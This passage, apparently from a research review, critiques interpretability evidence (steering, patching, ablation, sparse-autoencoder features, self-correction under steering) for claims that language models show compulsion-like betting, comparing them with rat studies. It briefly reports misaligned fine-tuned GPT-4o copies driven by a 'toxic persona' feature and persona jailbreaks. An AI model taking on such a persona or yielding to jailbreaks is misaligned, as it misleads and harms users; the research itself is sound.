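Steering can be just as uninformative about compulsion. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that a direction for tool use raised a model's web searches from about 15 to 187, and describes the result as "compulsive web searching". But a model that strongly preferred searching would search just as often, and the count doesn't show that searching had any downside for the model. The name "tool use" was also only partly right, because directions for five different traits, including deference, mainly made the model act more independently.

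### When the intervention misleads

Inferring an internal cause from a changed behaviour can also go wrong, because an intervention may reveal a cause that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explained how this happens in activation patching, using a toy network much like the one below.

The network has three hidden numbers. The first and third copy the input, and the second is always zero. The output is the third number plus twice the second, so the first has no effect on it. An input of 3 gives the hidden state (3, 0, 3) and an output of 3, and an input of 7 gives (7, 0, 7) and an output of 7. Patching from the run with input 7 into the run with input 3 along the direction $(1/\sqrt{2},\ 1/\sqrt{2},\ 0)$ adds (2, 2, 0) to the hidden state, which makes it (5, 2, 3) and changes the output to $3 + 2 \times 2 = 7$.

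This direction has no part in how the network normally works, even though the patch appears to succeed completely. The first number affects nothing, and the second changes only when somebody interferes with it.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) revisits a case in which patching one direction in a layer of a real language model cut the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, whereas replacing the layer's whole output changed it by only 8%. Even an edit no larger than the natural difference between two runs can cause this discrepancy by activating a pathway the model wasn't using. Some researchers reply that such effects can still be meaningful. For loss chasing, though, we want to know what the model does without intervention, so it would be worth comparing the effect of patching the betting direction with that of swapping the whole hidden state.

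#### Compensation after ablation

Removing a component from a model can make it look less important than it is, because later components often make up for some of the loss. Researchers found this in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect. The effect can be substantial. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that after ten components were removed from GPT-2 XL, the model's preference for the right answer recovered by 0.97 units, and about half of that came from remaining components that contributed more than before.

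Deleting a neuron can change a model's answer less than expected. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found a simpler explanation for this than backup components switching on. Suppose one neuron pushes the answer up by 10 and a later one always pushes back by 40% of that, for a net effect of 6. Deleting the first neuron also removes the pushback, so the answer falls by 6 rather than the expected 10, even though no backup has switched on.

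Ahmad and colleagues tested this by gradually turning down the key neurons' signal in four models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those pushed against the signal. This pattern held only within the signal's natural range. LLaMA kept about three-quarters of its betting after Lee and colleagues removed the betting direction. Some of that remaining betting could be due to later components compensating for the removal, so the direction may matter more than the figure suggests.

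#### States the model never reaches

A model's later layers learn to process the hidden states that training produces. If an intervention creates a very different state, how those layers respond may be weak evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three common intervention methods, including patching along a difference of averages and editing with sparse autoencoders, all pushed hidden states outside their natural distribution.

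Neuroscientists have the same worry. Zare cites an experiment on the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, in which the effects of stimulation built up and lasted when it followed the natural pattern of activity but faded when it didn't.

Lu and colleagues also used a gentler method. They measured how far along the Assistant direction a model's states normally fall, and adjusted a state only when it dropped below a chosen point in that range. This cut harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without hurting the models' scores on standard tests. The method keeps one measurement within its normal range, but the state as a whole could still be unusual.

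#### More than one explanation that fits

A direction can work for steering and still contain much that is irrelevant. If adding $v$ raises the bets and adding $w$ does nothing, then adding $v + w$ will raise the bets about as well as $v$. There are many possible choices of $w$. For each of several traits, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 50 random directions orthogonal to the trait's steering vector, and nearly all had a negligible effect. A betting direction could therefore include a large component for casino vocabulary, and steering alone would not reveal it.

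The same goes for circuits, the sets of connected components that researchers identify as carrying out a task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits that did the same job in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. It matters which explanation is right here because role play and a standing disposition predict different behaviour in new roles, though it may not matter much when the candidates all predict the same behaviour.

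#### Plausible features in random networks

Researchers usually work out what a sparse autoencoder feature means from the text that activates it most. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, automated tests rated the features about as easy to interpret as features from trained models, probably because even a random network preserves some of the patterns in its input.

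In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied autoencoders to trained language models, with part of each autoencoder fixed at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. For making targeted changes to a model's output, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. The researchers also created artificial data with 3,200 known features. On the more realistic version of this data, three of the four designs they tested found only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, although they reproduced the data fairly well.

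These results show that the standard tests are too easy, not that every feature is meaningless. The toxic persona feature is supported by more than a plausible label, because steering with it worked on several retrained copies of GPT-4o. But a feature named "gambling urge" after someone read a few examples would be very weak evidence of an urge.

### Models that correct themselves

Models can also resist steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B with a feature for body positions and asked it how to calculate probabilities. It started to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. Then, with the steering still on, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible answer.

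The model recovered like this in 3.8% of steered replies, and four smaller models did so in less than 1%. None of 7,892 replies without steering contained a restart. The recovery looks a lot like a person struggling against an urge, which raises the question of what the model is responding to.

McKenzie and colleagues copied the off-topic openings into new replies and let the model continue without steering. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. About 95% of the restarts without steering improved the answer, compared with about half of those under steering. The off-topic text was therefore enough to prompt a restart without the model detecting any steering.

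It is harder to explain why the model stayed on topic after a restart. If the only reason was that its recent text was on topic, any relevant opening of the same length should have helped as much as the model's own corrections. Such an opening raised the average relevance score from about 9 to 30 out of 100, but the corrections raised it to about 55. The corrections may simply have been more useful text to continue from, or something inside the model may have helped keep it on topic. Setting 26 features to zero reduced restarts by a quarter, while removing random features did not, so those 26 features seem to contribute to restarts.

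McKenzie and colleagues also trained a smaller model on written examples of self-correction. It restarted more often, but its restarts were no more successful. This was only one training method, but it shows that a model can learn to write like someone regaining control without getting better at correcting itself. A gambling model that writes "I should stop" and then bets again could likewise have learned to do this from written examples.

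An instruction to get back on track raised the share of replies with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. Telling a model to monitor itself could therefore, by itself, make the same direction look weaker when it is used to steer the model towards betting, so experiments should record whether the prompt includes such an instruction.

### Compared with rats and mice

The experiments on persistent rats and mice suggested five things that make an intervention persuasive. Work on language models already does well on several of them.

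| What strengthens the case | Rats and mice | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| A difference exists before anyone intervenes | Some animals persisted under shock and others stopped. | Wang and colleagues compared misaligned copies of GPT-4o with well-behaved ones. Lee and colleagues compared large and small bets by the same model. |
| The intervention changes that difference | Researchers altered neurons or connections that differed between the groups. | Wang and colleagues steered with features whose activity had risen in the misaligned copies. |
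| It works in both directions | Strengthening a pathway produced persistence, and weakening it reduced persistence. | Adding the toxic persona feature caused misalignment, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment. Gemma's betting direction also worked both ways. |
| Controls rule out general disruption | Researchers tested pain and movement, and ran sessions without shocks. | Lee and colleagues used random directions. Wang and colleagues limited how incoherent the replies could become. |
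| The difference is tied to history | Measurements of the neurons came only after the punishment. | Wang and colleagues measured the same model before and after training. |

Some causal experiments can be done better in a model than in any animal. A researcher can run a model twice from exactly the same hidden state, once with the intervention and once without, whereas a rat remembers the first trial during the second. Researchers can also record every weight and activation in a model at any stage of training, which brain slices don't allow.

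Wang and colleagues' study does well on every row of the table, but the feature they found is best explained as a character from fiction. The table's criteria were drawn from rats, which don't play characters, so language models need at least one more criterion. The effect should hold across unrelated roles and persist when the character is removed.

The other gaps concern compulsion. None of these language-model experiments has an equivalent of the shocks or of the sessions without them. The misaligned copies of GPT-4o lost nothing by giving bad answers, and Claude lost nothing by preferring one activity to another. The models lost money on the slot machine on average, but Lee and colleagues didn't test the betting direction in a version that was free to play, or offer a different reward at the same cost.

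No one has shown that copies of a model with the same training split into those that persist under a penalty and those that stop, as the rats did. Wang and colleagues trained three copies on each set of advice from different random starting points, so the method is practical. Training copies this way on a betting game, and then adding a penalty, would allow a much closer comparison with Chen and colleagues' two groups of rats.
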